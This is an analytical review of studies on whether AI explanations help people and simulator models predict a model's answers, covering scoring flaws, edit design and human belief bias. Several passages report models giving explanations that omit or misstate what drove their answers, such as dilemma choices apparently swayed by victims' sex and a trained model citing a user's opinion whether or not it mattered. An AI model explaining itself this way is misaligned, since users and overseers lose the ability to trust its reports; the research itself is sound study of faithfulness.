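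Twenty-eight volunteers also made predictions, using explanations from GPT-4. The table gives their accuracy for each type of edit, next to the stronger judge's gain from GPT-4's chains of thought. The second column shows how often the edit changed the task model's answer.

| Type of edit | Answer changed | People, no explanation | People, with explanation | Stronger judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
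| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 56% | 54% | +20.5 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5% | 46% | 47% | +14.9 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 51.7% | 58% | 58% | +18.0 |
| Presupposition flip | 53.4% | 36% | 40% | +18.6 |
| Contextualisation | 34.9% | 76% | 82% | +1.0 |
| Lexical substitution | 40.1% | 76% | 80% | +15.1 |
| Scalar adjustment | 39.7% | 82% | 84% | +23.4 |

How useful GPT-4's chains of thought appear depends on both the type of edit and the judge. They barely helped the stronger judge on contextualised questions, but it gained 23 points on scalar adjustments. The weaker judge gained 21.5 points on the same contextualised questions. Before seeing explanations, the stronger judge was already right 82.2% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the weaker one.

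The scoring inflates the judges' gains, because Hong and Roth counted it as a wrong answer when a judge said it couldn't guess. On the follow-ups written by GPT-4, the weaker judge made a prediction for 56.6% of questions when it didn't see GPT-4's chains of thought and for 91.4% when it did. Its score rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had guessed the rest and got half of them right, its score would have risen by about 16 points instead of 33. By the same estimate, the stronger judge's gain on these questions would fall from 15 points to about 7.

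### More confident, but hardly more accurate

The volunteers always had to choose "yes" or "no", so their scores don't have this problem. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

There were 700 answers in each phase. If we treat the two phases as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026.

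The 2-point gain is therefore smaller than its standard error of 2.6 points. The same people answered the same questions in both phases, so the phases were not independent and the comparison is more precise than that standard error implies. But a net gain of 14 correct answers would be significant only if people had changed no more than about 51 of their 700 answers, and even that calculation ignores similarities between answers from the same person.

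In their abstract, Hong and Roth write that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". The data don't support this for humans. Their accuracy fell for one type of edit and stayed the same for another, and the overall gain could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth are more careful when they discuss the human results, calling the improvements "modest and uneven". People's confidence rose much more, which is a bad sign if accuracy barely changed, because a loan officer who is surer of her predictions but no better at them is less likely to check them.

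### Repeating the original answer

Hase and Bansal balanced their edits so that an observer who always repeated the original answer would score only 50%. Without balancing, this strategy's score equals the share of edits that leave the answer unchanged. If a researcher raises each applicant's income by $500, hardly any decisions will change, so an officer who always predicts the original decision will nearly always be right.

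In Hong and Roth's full set of questions, always repeating the original answer would score 65.1% on contextualised questions, 46.6% on presupposition flips, and 54.0% on average across the seven question types. These scores are a more useful comparison than 50%, and they are easy to calculate. Some volunteers said they used this strategy when the follow-up was close to a paraphrase of the original question. They were usually right without the explanation, so it couldn't help them much.

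On presupposition flips, people did worse than a coin toss both times. The Oscars example suggests why the explanations helped little there. GPT-4 explained that Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight, would probably get damaged, and would disrupt the game. When the follow-up removes the first problem, a reader can't tell whether the other two are enough for the model to answer "no" again.

Explanations made the judges repeat the original answer less often, especially when that answer was factually wrong. A model that makes a mistake once may well make it again, so repeating wrong answers less often isn't necessarily the clear benefit that Hong and Roth see in it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model says that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can, so a good observer should expect it to make the same mistake about pigs.

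### Edits that test too little, or the wrong thing

Mayne and colleagues describe three common problems with edits. First, many tests change only one thing at a time. An explanation may be right that both age and cholesterol matter to a diagnosis, but a test that never changes them together can't show whether the explanation also captures how they interact.

Second, some edits produce inputs that resemble no real case. Inserting random words can do this, and so can the word swaps that Hase and Bansal used. When Mayne and colleagues applied an existing method for editing one concept at a time to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients, and even a correct prediction about such a patient has little practical value.

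The third problem is that an edit can test knowledge the explanation doesn't cover. One example question that Chen and colleagues gave their question-writing models is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The task model answers "no", because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. To predict the answer, an observer must know what weight the task model would use for a dollar bill. If that weight is wrong, the model may answer "no" even though it compares weights exactly as the explanation describes, and the failed prediction will count against the explanation.

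Chen and colleagues knew that people and models may have different background knowledge. They told annotators to use their own where the explanation didn't cover something, because checking the model's knowledge for every question would take too long. Some outside knowledge is hard to avoid. The pig question works only if the observer and the model share the background knowledge that pigs are omnivores. If researchers removed every question like this, only near-paraphrases would remain, and a highly general explanation would lose most of its advantage.

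### Real records and measured effects

To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues take their edited inputs from existing data. For each record, they find other real records that differ in one or two features, such as two employees who differ only in salary and overtime. They tested 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets and found that explanations did help other language models predict the answers. The method is easy to apply to tables, but there is no obvious way to count the features in which two essays differ. For text, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* instead leaves the passage unchanged and asks a different question about it. This keeps the passage natural, although the new question may still require outside knowledge.

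In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) choose edits by measuring their effects. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the code's "max" and "min" parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The observer must predict whether an edit like this will change the behaviour.

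An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency changes by at most 15. The test leaves out edits in between, so a single lucky or unlucky response can't decide the correct answer. The edits that count as not changing the behaviour are also plausible, because the system selected them as worth trying.

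Karvonen and colleagues also filter out edits that change several things at once, since these don't show which change had the effect. Mayne and colleagues instead want edits that change more than one feature, probably because they are studying a different question. Changing one thing is better for finding the cause of a particular behaviour, while changing several is better for checking whether an explanation describes how the model weighs its reasons. Karvonen and colleagues' second filter removes unstable behaviour, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. This is reasonable, but it limits the test to behaviour that someone could hope to explain. They report that their conclusions are the same without the filters.

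Narrow edits can make a method look much better than it is. Many tests put a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and then create the edited input by removing it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method for more faithful reasoning that gained 35 percentage points on these tests but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

The bank should therefore choose edits that match what its officers will do with the explanations. If they advise refused applicants, the test should change things an applicant can change, such as debt or savings, and include enough cases close to the network's threshold that always predicting "refuse" doesn't score well. If they check for discrimination, the test should change the postcode and leave the finances alone, even though most refused applicants will never ask about that.

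## Do language models' own explanations make them more predictable?

If the bank replaced its network with a language model, an officer could ask the model why it refused an applicant. Two studies from 2026 differ on whether the reply would help her predict the model. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped simulators predict all 18 models tested, but Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit when two models explained their own unusual behaviour.

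### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

The 18 task models belong to the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They range from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a description, chose between two answers (for example, that a patient has heart disease or does not), and explained its choice.

Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of closely matching inputs from each of seven datasets. Five contain records of real people and cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and bank marketing. The sixth is synthetic and covers employees who leave their jobs. The researchers generated the seventh, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

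Five language models acted as simulators: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each received the first record, the task model's answer to it and the second record, then predicted the task model's answer to the second. Each did this once with the explanation and once without. The gain can't come from practice, because a language model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next.

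### Dividing the gain by the room for improvement

A simulator that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. To compare task models that are easy to predict with ones that are hard to predict, Mayne and colleagues define normalised simulatability gain as

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is simulation accuracy without explanations and A₁ is accuracy with them. A rise from 70% to 79% covers 9 of the 30 points available, and a rise from 90% to 93% covers 3 of 10, so both give a normalised gain of 30%. In both cases, the explanations removed 30% of the simulator's errors, after subtracting any new errors they caused.

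The table shows six of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of pairs on which all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Task model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% | 7.4% |
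| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Across all 18 models, raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%, the highest being for Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models wrote more useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 reason for longer before answering also had little effect.

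The gains varied more by subject. Averaged over the task models, the normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so simulators would have done better without its explanations. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested had gains of 9.4% and 2.9%. Models may explain themselves worse on ethical subjects, but Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in too many other ways to say why the gains vary.

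If a task model's answers to the same question vary, no one can predict them perfectly. To measure this limit, the researchers had two models answer the second question in each pair many times, then calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This observer's normalised gain would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations provided about 46% of the possible gain for Qwen and about 38% for Gemma.

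Normalised gain can fall even when training makes a model more predictable. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that can train a model either to state more accurate rules about its behaviour or to follow the rules it states. Training the model to follow its rules raised the accuracy of a simulator that never saw them from 73.0% to 78.5%. If accuracy with the rules had stayed at 82%, the normalised gain would have fallen from 33% to 16%. Normalised gain is therefore better for comparing explanations of an unchanged model than for judging whether training has made a model easier to predict.

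### Do explanations only make simulators more cautious?

Without explanations, the simulators expected the task model's answer to change too often. When the model gave the same answer to both records, they wrongly predicted different answers 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, they made this error 12% to 20% of the time.

This could account for much of the gain. With Qwen3-32B as the simulator, these false alarms fell from 38.8% to 20.4%. If the task models kept their answer on half of the pairs, that drop would add 9.2 points to the simulator's accuracy, out of a total gain of 11.9. If they kept it on three quarters of the pairs, the drop would add 13.8 points, which is more than the total gain, so the explanations must have made the simulator worse at spotting real changes.

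Mayne and colleagues think the explanations correct a bias. They may be right, since a simulator that learns the diagnosis depends on glucose will stop expecting it to change when only age differs. But any text that argues for the original answer might also persuade a simulator to repeat it, even if the reasons given have nothing to do with the task model.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

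Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help as much by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and excluded simulators related to the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives normalised gains.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
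|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Self-explanations did better than another model's explanations in every family, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But these differences are in points of normalised gain, and they amount to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of simulation accuracy. Another model's explanation provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of what helped the simulators was not specific to the model they were predicting.

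In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman with a degree and a low salary would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, and Sonnet 4.5 cited her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. After an edit to her record gave her a postgraduate degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted both models' answers to the edited record correctly when given each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

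Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged access to how they reach their answers. They acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the hidden reasoning that most of these models write before they answer. The Gemma 3 models write no hidden reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, though it shrank to 0.8 when the researchers included all four Gemma models.

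A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 learned from its training data that new employees tend to leave. This association would influence both its predictions and its explanations, even if the model couldn't observe its own reasoning. Researchers could test this by replacing the self-explanation with the same model's general account of why employees leave. If simulators did just as well, the advantage would come from what the model had learned about employees in general, not from any access to how it reached this answer.

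The outside model was also a weak comparison. It explained its own answer, which happened to match the task model's, and it had no examples of the task model's behaviour to learn from. Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained both models on the same 23,944 examples of how one of them responds to edited prompts, then asked both to predict the effects of new edits. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Mayne and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs, because an outside model trained on thousands of those outputs might have closed the gap of one percentage point.

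### When every simulator is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. About 15% of the smallest Qwen model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6% to 9% of those from the proprietary models they list.

In one of the dilemmas, a car carrying two male doctors, a male executive and another man can continue into a concrete barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also chose to continue in the first case, for a similar stated reason, and to swerve in the second. Someone who believed either model's explanation would have wrongly predicted,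 with confidence, that it would continue in both cases.

The example suggests that the models weighed the victims' sex and didn't mention it, but each model answered each dilemma only once, so chance may have played a part. The same problem affects the overall rates. By the calculation above, even an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answers would be wrong about 6% of the time, so some of its 7.4% may come from answers nobody could have predicted. The definition also includes pairs that the simulators would have gotten wrong even without the explanation, in which case the explanation didn't mislead them.

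Most of these failures don't look like attempts to hide bias. On the income records, they were 1.6 times as common when the person's education differed between the two records as when it didn't, while differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. Some individual cases do look like hidden bias. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married and a low income for a divorced black woman whose record was otherwise the same. Its explanation for the first prediction was mainly that the woman was a manager, and it mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed, we can't tell from this pair which one mattered.

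### Written reasons or highlighted sentences

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, compares language models' own explanations of their answers with feature attributions put into words. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or declined to answer when the passage didn't contain the information. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, saw one question with a model's answer and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. There were 1,204 such pairs of questions.

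The researchers found the attributions by altering parts of the passage and recording how the answer changed. They then inserted the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much each explanation raised the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
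|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Post hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Chains of thought helped most, and a quoted sentence helped much more than the model's own post hoc explanation. Rewriting the attribution in more fluent English removed most of its value, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how well they read.

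An explanation of one answer can help predict the answer to a different question. In one case, a passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the model's reasoning included this fact. The next question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini predicted a date when it didn't have the reasoning, and correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer when it did, though the reasoning had practically given the answer already. When the researchers used Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself, so most of the benefit carried over to other models, as in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

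The advantage of chains of thought may be specific to this task. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations written for users helped simulators more than the models' hidden reasoning did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. Simulators may have had trouble finding what mattered in the longer text, whereas the models were asked to list the most important factors in their explanations.

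### Explaining unusual behaviour

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of the unusual behaviour that their CHIVE system finds, such as Gemma's mistake about the code with the "max" and "min" parameters. They asked Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. The explanations gave them no advantage over reading the original prompt and response.

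The researchers then trained both models on CHIVE's reports, which list the likely causes of a behaviour and the experiments that support them. After this training, the models' explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the explanations being specific and confident but often wrong. A strong simulator can already predict well from the prompt and response, so relying on wrong explanations reduces its accuracy more.

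A separate test shows that the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to give one type of explanation whether or not it was true. Users described a personal dispute, said who they thought was to blame, and asked for a verdict. After training, the model cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of cases where its verdict depended heavily on that opinion, and in 82% of cases where the verdict would have been much the same without it.

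Tools that look inside the model didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, and had it rate how likely each edit was to change the model's behaviour. Its score was how often it rated an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. One of the tools often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

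### Why the results differ

Qwen3-8B was a task model in both studies. Its explanations raised simulation accuracy by 8.1 points for Mayne and colleagues but not at all for Karvonen and colleagues, who had turned its reasoning off. Turning reasoning off is probably not the main reason for the difference, because extra reasoning mattered little for the two models on which Mayne and colleagues tested it.

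Simulator strength affects the size of the gain. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5. The difference is smaller after normalising, with gains of about 33% to 36% for the weaker simulators and 23% to 24% for the stronger ones, though the figures for the stronger ones rest on about a sixth as many predictions. Yet Gemma-3-12B, which is smaller than any of those simulators, gained nothing from the untrained explanations of unusual behaviour, so simulator strength can't fully explain the disagreement.

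The tasks and edits are a more likely reason. A patient record has at most 13 features, so an explanation that lists three as most important will often include the ones that change. An edit to a long prompt can change any phrase, including one the explanation doesn't mention. Karvonen and colleagues also chose behaviour that was hard to anticipate, often mistakes, which a model may be less able to explain than an ordinary classification. Even on records, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations of Qwen3-32B's answers helped less as more features were allowed to change.

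The simulators also started with different information. On the records, a simulator without the explanation saw only a one-word answer, so even a rough account of the reasons gave it new information. In the August study, a simulator without the explanation saw the full response, which often contained clues to what had gone wrong. Giving simulators the same amount of information for both kinds of task would show how much this difference matters.

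The bank's loan applications are much more like the records than like long prompts. So the officer can reasonably hope that the model's explanation of an ordinary refusal will help her predict similar cases, but she has much less reason to rely on its explanation of why it misread a payslip.

### Newer models and human readers

Mayne and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2026, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones they tested. By August, Karvonen and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as simulators. The percentages for particular models are therefore out of date, but the method should still work. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (September 2026) uses normalised gain for multiple-choice questions that a model answers with step-by-step reasoning.

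None of the simulators in these studies were people. The gains on patient records show that these simulators didn't ignore the explanations, whereas Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators in other automated tests do. But in Hong and Roth's study, human volunteers gained only two points from explanations that helped language models far more. Mayne and colleagues' pairs would suit a test with people, because the records are short and every prediction is a choice between two answers.

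## Are people predicting the model, or only solving the task?

When a model is usually right, someone can predict it well by answering the question herself. Suppose the bank's network is right about 90% of applicants and the loan officer is right about 70%. She predicts the network's verdict on each applicant by giving her own. If she is equally accurate on the applicants the network gets right and wrong, she matches it 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. Then an explanation draws her attention to missed payments she would have overlooked, and her own accuracy rises to 85%. She now matches the network 78% of the time, a simulation gain of 12 points, but she is still thinking only about the borrowers, and a colleague's note about the missed payments would have helped just as much.

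For questions with two possible answers, the gain from this strategy is

(2a − 1) × (h₂ − h₁)

where a is the model's accuracy, and h₁ and h₂ are the observer's own accuracy before and after the explanation. A control group without explanations can't remove this gain, because only the people with explanations get better at the task.

### Highlights that help people answer the question

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, recorded how often people matched the model and how often they gave the correct answer. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits what one already believes. Here, it leads people to predict the answer they think is true.

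Participants read a question and a Wikipedia passage, then marked the words they expected a BERT model to pick as its answer. One model had ordinary training and got about 75% of the questions right. The researchers had trained another to pick the passage's first occurrence of the question's last word, and it was right only about 15% of the time. Some participants saw highlights on the words that one of two methods scored highest. All participants saw the model's real answer after each question.

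| Highlights | Ordinary model: matched the model | Ordinary model: correct answer | Odd model: matched the model | Odd model: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 46% | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% | 58% | 22% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 81% | 69% | 6% |

With the ordinary model, highlights greatly improved people's predictions, but improved their own answers just as much. With integrated gradients, people answered correctly more often than the model did, so they can't have just been copying it. We can't tell how much of the 39-point gain came from learning about the model.

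To match the odd model, people had to give up the correct answer, and the highlights led many of them to do so. That is better evidence that they learned something about the model. However, the highlights were on the passage people were asked about and may have just marked the model's answer, which would be label leakage. The two methods also ranked in the opposite order on the ordinary model, so a researcher who tested only that model would have picked the other method. The groups were small, with 123 people across 12 conditions.

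### Three things a person can be right about

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate the kinds of knowledge that a score can mix up. For an input x, the task decision boundary, f, gives the true answer f(x), and the model decision boundary, g, gives the model's output g(x). Model error, z(x), is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they don't. A person has her own idea of each, written fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ. H stands for her intuitions about the task, such as the belief that older people are less likely to reoffend.

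A simulation test compares a person's prediction of the model, gᴴ, with the model's actual prediction, g. Chen and colleagues call a task emulation if people already know the true answers, as when identifying the topic of a news article, and discovery if they don't, as when spotting fake reviews or predicting reoffending. In an emulation task with the model's output hidden, a person's knowledge of the true answer influences her prediction of the model, so the test may partly measure how well she can solve the task.

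They then prove two theorems about how an explanation can help someone who has no intuitions about the task. An explanation can improve her predictions of the model's output if she can't see that output. Once she sees it, she can't learn anything more from an explanation about the true answer or whether the model is wrong. Their example is an alien who doesn't understand human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model puts texts with this string of letters under "sports". But the alien doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell whether the model is right.

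The argument that explanations need human intuition applies to judging whether the model is correct, but not to simulating it, where an explanation can in principle work without any intuition.

### Do the premises hold?

The proof assumes that the explanation comes from the model alone. This is true of gradients and LIME, but not of a prototype that the observer sees with its true label, because the label is information about the task. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information, for example by telling the observer that the model is 90% accurate when a certain word is important to its output.

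They also assume that the output is the model's best guess and that the explanation contains nothing that could improve it. This seems too strong if the explanation reveals how confident the model was. LIME's total of 0.41 for the "cynical" film review was close to the cut-off of 0.5, and if a model's confidence is well calibrated, its outputs near the cut-off are wrong more often. Even the alien could use these totals to rank the outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. The totals wouldn't change the alien's best yes-or-no answer, since an uncertain output is still more likely to be right than wrong. The second theorem therefore appears to hold for yes-or-no judgments but not for degrees of trust.

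A third assumption is that people process all the available information rationally, so the first theorem is an upper limit. Explanations can help people predict a model under this theorem, but it is also consistent with all the experiments in which they didn't. Finally, the proofs cover one input at a time and keep the person's intuitions fixed, whereas participants in a test with a training phase learn from one example to the next. Chen and colleagues argue in an appendix that, without intuitions about the task, such learning is still limited to what the model itself contains.

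All real participants have some intuition, but the theorems still apply to them. The theorems imply that if an explanation of this kind helps people judge whether a model is right, their intuitions must have contributed.

### An experiment on intuition

Chen and colleagues also recruited 242 people on Prolific to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw eight profiles, along with an invented model's output for each and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly decided it. Each profile described either someone in their twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties who had left education after middle school. For 106 participants, the labels "feature A" and "feature B" replaced education and age.

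Of the 136 people who saw the real labels, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. The table shows how often these 70 agreed with the model.

| Model's output | Highlight on education | Highlight on age |
|---|---|---|
| Fits their intuition | 90.71% | 83.57% |
| Contradicts their intuition | 22.14% | 25.00% |

Results differed by about 60 points or more depending on whether the output fitted people's intuition. Chen and colleagues point out that this could happen even if everyone ignored the highlights. The clearest evidence that explanations mattered is the 7-point difference in the top row, where the outputs were the same and only the highlight changed (p = .017).

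The paper also reports that people agreed with the model more often when they couldn't see what the features were (70.64% of the time) than when they could (54.32%). But in an appendix table that breaks down agreement by type of profile, the figures for the group that couldn't see the features average only about 45%. That would reverse the finding, so the result is hard to rely on. The experiment also didn't measure simulation, since participants saw the output and then gave their own view of the person's income. The same intuitions would probably affect predictions of a hidden output, but that needs a separate test.

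### A helpful intuition and a misleading one

Suppose LIME gives the word "terrible" a large negative weight in a film review. Someone who speaks English can guess that the classifier also counts "awful" and "dreadful" against a film, and she will usually be right. The alien would have learned about only one word. For a review that says "The acting is terrible, but I laughed all the way through," she would predict "positive" if she gave her own verdict, but if she remembers the size of the weight, she may correctly predict that the classifier will output "negative". Her knowledge of English supplements the explanation by helping her apply what she learned about the classifier to new sentences.

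Intuition is less helpful with a hospital scanner. Suppose staff use one scanner mainly for very ill patients, and it prints a label in the corner of each X-ray. Out of 1,000 images, 200 have the label, and 160 of these patients have the disease. Among the other 800, only 80 do. A model that outputs "disease" for every image with the label and "no disease" for the rest is right about 880 images. A radiologist who ignores the label and is right about 95% of all images will match the model on 842 of them (0.95 × 880 where both are right, plus 0.05 × 120 where both are wrong).

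The radiologist scores 84% without knowing anything about how the model works. If a heatmap highlights the printed label in the corner, she may dismiss it as a glitch because a label is not a symptom. A lay person who takes the heatmap literally could predict all 1,000 outputs. The radiologist's mistake would become obvious at a hospital without such labels, where the model would output "no disease" for every patient.

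The word "Chicago" in hotel reviews is a real example. Chen and colleagues explain that it is a useful clue for detecting fake reviews in their dataset, because crowd workers wrote the fake ones about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. Yet they first mention it as a word that people know shouldn't be used to detect fake reviews, so people can suspect an error when a model relies on it. Someone who trusted that intuition would doubt some of the model's correct outputs.

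### Predicting decisions in a familiar subject

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) kept a system's logic the same and changed only how familiar the subject was. One group learned about an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and another about an app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. The chemical cases used the same values as the alcohol cases under new labels, so units of alcohol became pH, for example. Participants studied 16 decisions with explanations and then predicted 16 new ones without them.

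In the first experiment, with 177 people, the apps' decisions were correct. In a later experiment, with 184 different people, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so drinking less could put someone over the limit.

| Decisions | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 56% |
| Reversed | 42% | 52% |

If people had relied only on what they knew about alcohol, reversing the decisions would have turned 66% into 34%. They scored 42%, so they must have learned something from the examples. We can separate the two effects by assuming that learning adds the same number of points in both experiments, while prior knowledge adds points in the first and subtracts the same number in the second. Learning then contributes 4 points for both alcohol and chemicals, while prior knowledge contributes 12 for alcohol and 2 for chemicals. On this estimate, people learned little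 about either app, and the higher score for the correct alcohol app came from what they already knew. The estimate is rough because different people took part in the two experiments. There was also no group without explanations, so the 4 points may come from the examples alone.

People were more confident about alcohol than about chemicals even when the app's decisions were reversed and they did worse than chance. Celar and Byrne suggest that people assume an AI system is trying to reach the right answer and can do so. They acknowledge that an app that is always wrong is an extreme case, but the same assumption could lead people to mispredict a good model when it makes an occasional strange mistake.

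### Reading reasons into highlights

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a theory of how this assumption affects the way people read heatmaps. Without an explanation, people expect an AI system to decide as they would. When they see a heatmap, they compare it with the explanation they would have given. In a preregistered study, the theory's numerical predictions matched people's guesses about an image classifier.

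People can misread even a simple highlight. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences each, with the words in different shades of red. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shades were random, so the ratings should have depended only on the colour.

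Colour had by far the strongest effect, but workers also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words. They seem to have partly rated what would have mattered to them instead of what mattered to the model. One worker gave a full stop only 3 points despite its red shading, because they couldn't see why it would be important. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area.

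The effect of word length appeared again in a German study and in one that used real highlights from integrated gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also reports it for SHAP scores on Wikipedia texts. The effect of positive and negative words is less certain, because it wasn't significant with integrated gradients and the German study didn't test it. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, but people who see a bar chart can still think that a full stop is irrelevant.

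People also have to decide what a highlight is for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes two natural readings. A reader may take the highlighted words as a summary that the model made before deciding, or as evidence it picked afterwards to support its decision. Changing the other words shouldn't affect the output if the highlight is a summary, but it might if the highlight is evidence.

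The paper illustrates the danger with an imaginary system in which one component selects words from a film review and another classifies the review from those words alone. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes on "disappointed", and the second outputs "negative". The highlight correctly shows what the second component received, but a reader who takes it as a summary will expect the output to stay the same if "Hawaii" replaces "Iran". The output actually changes to "positive".

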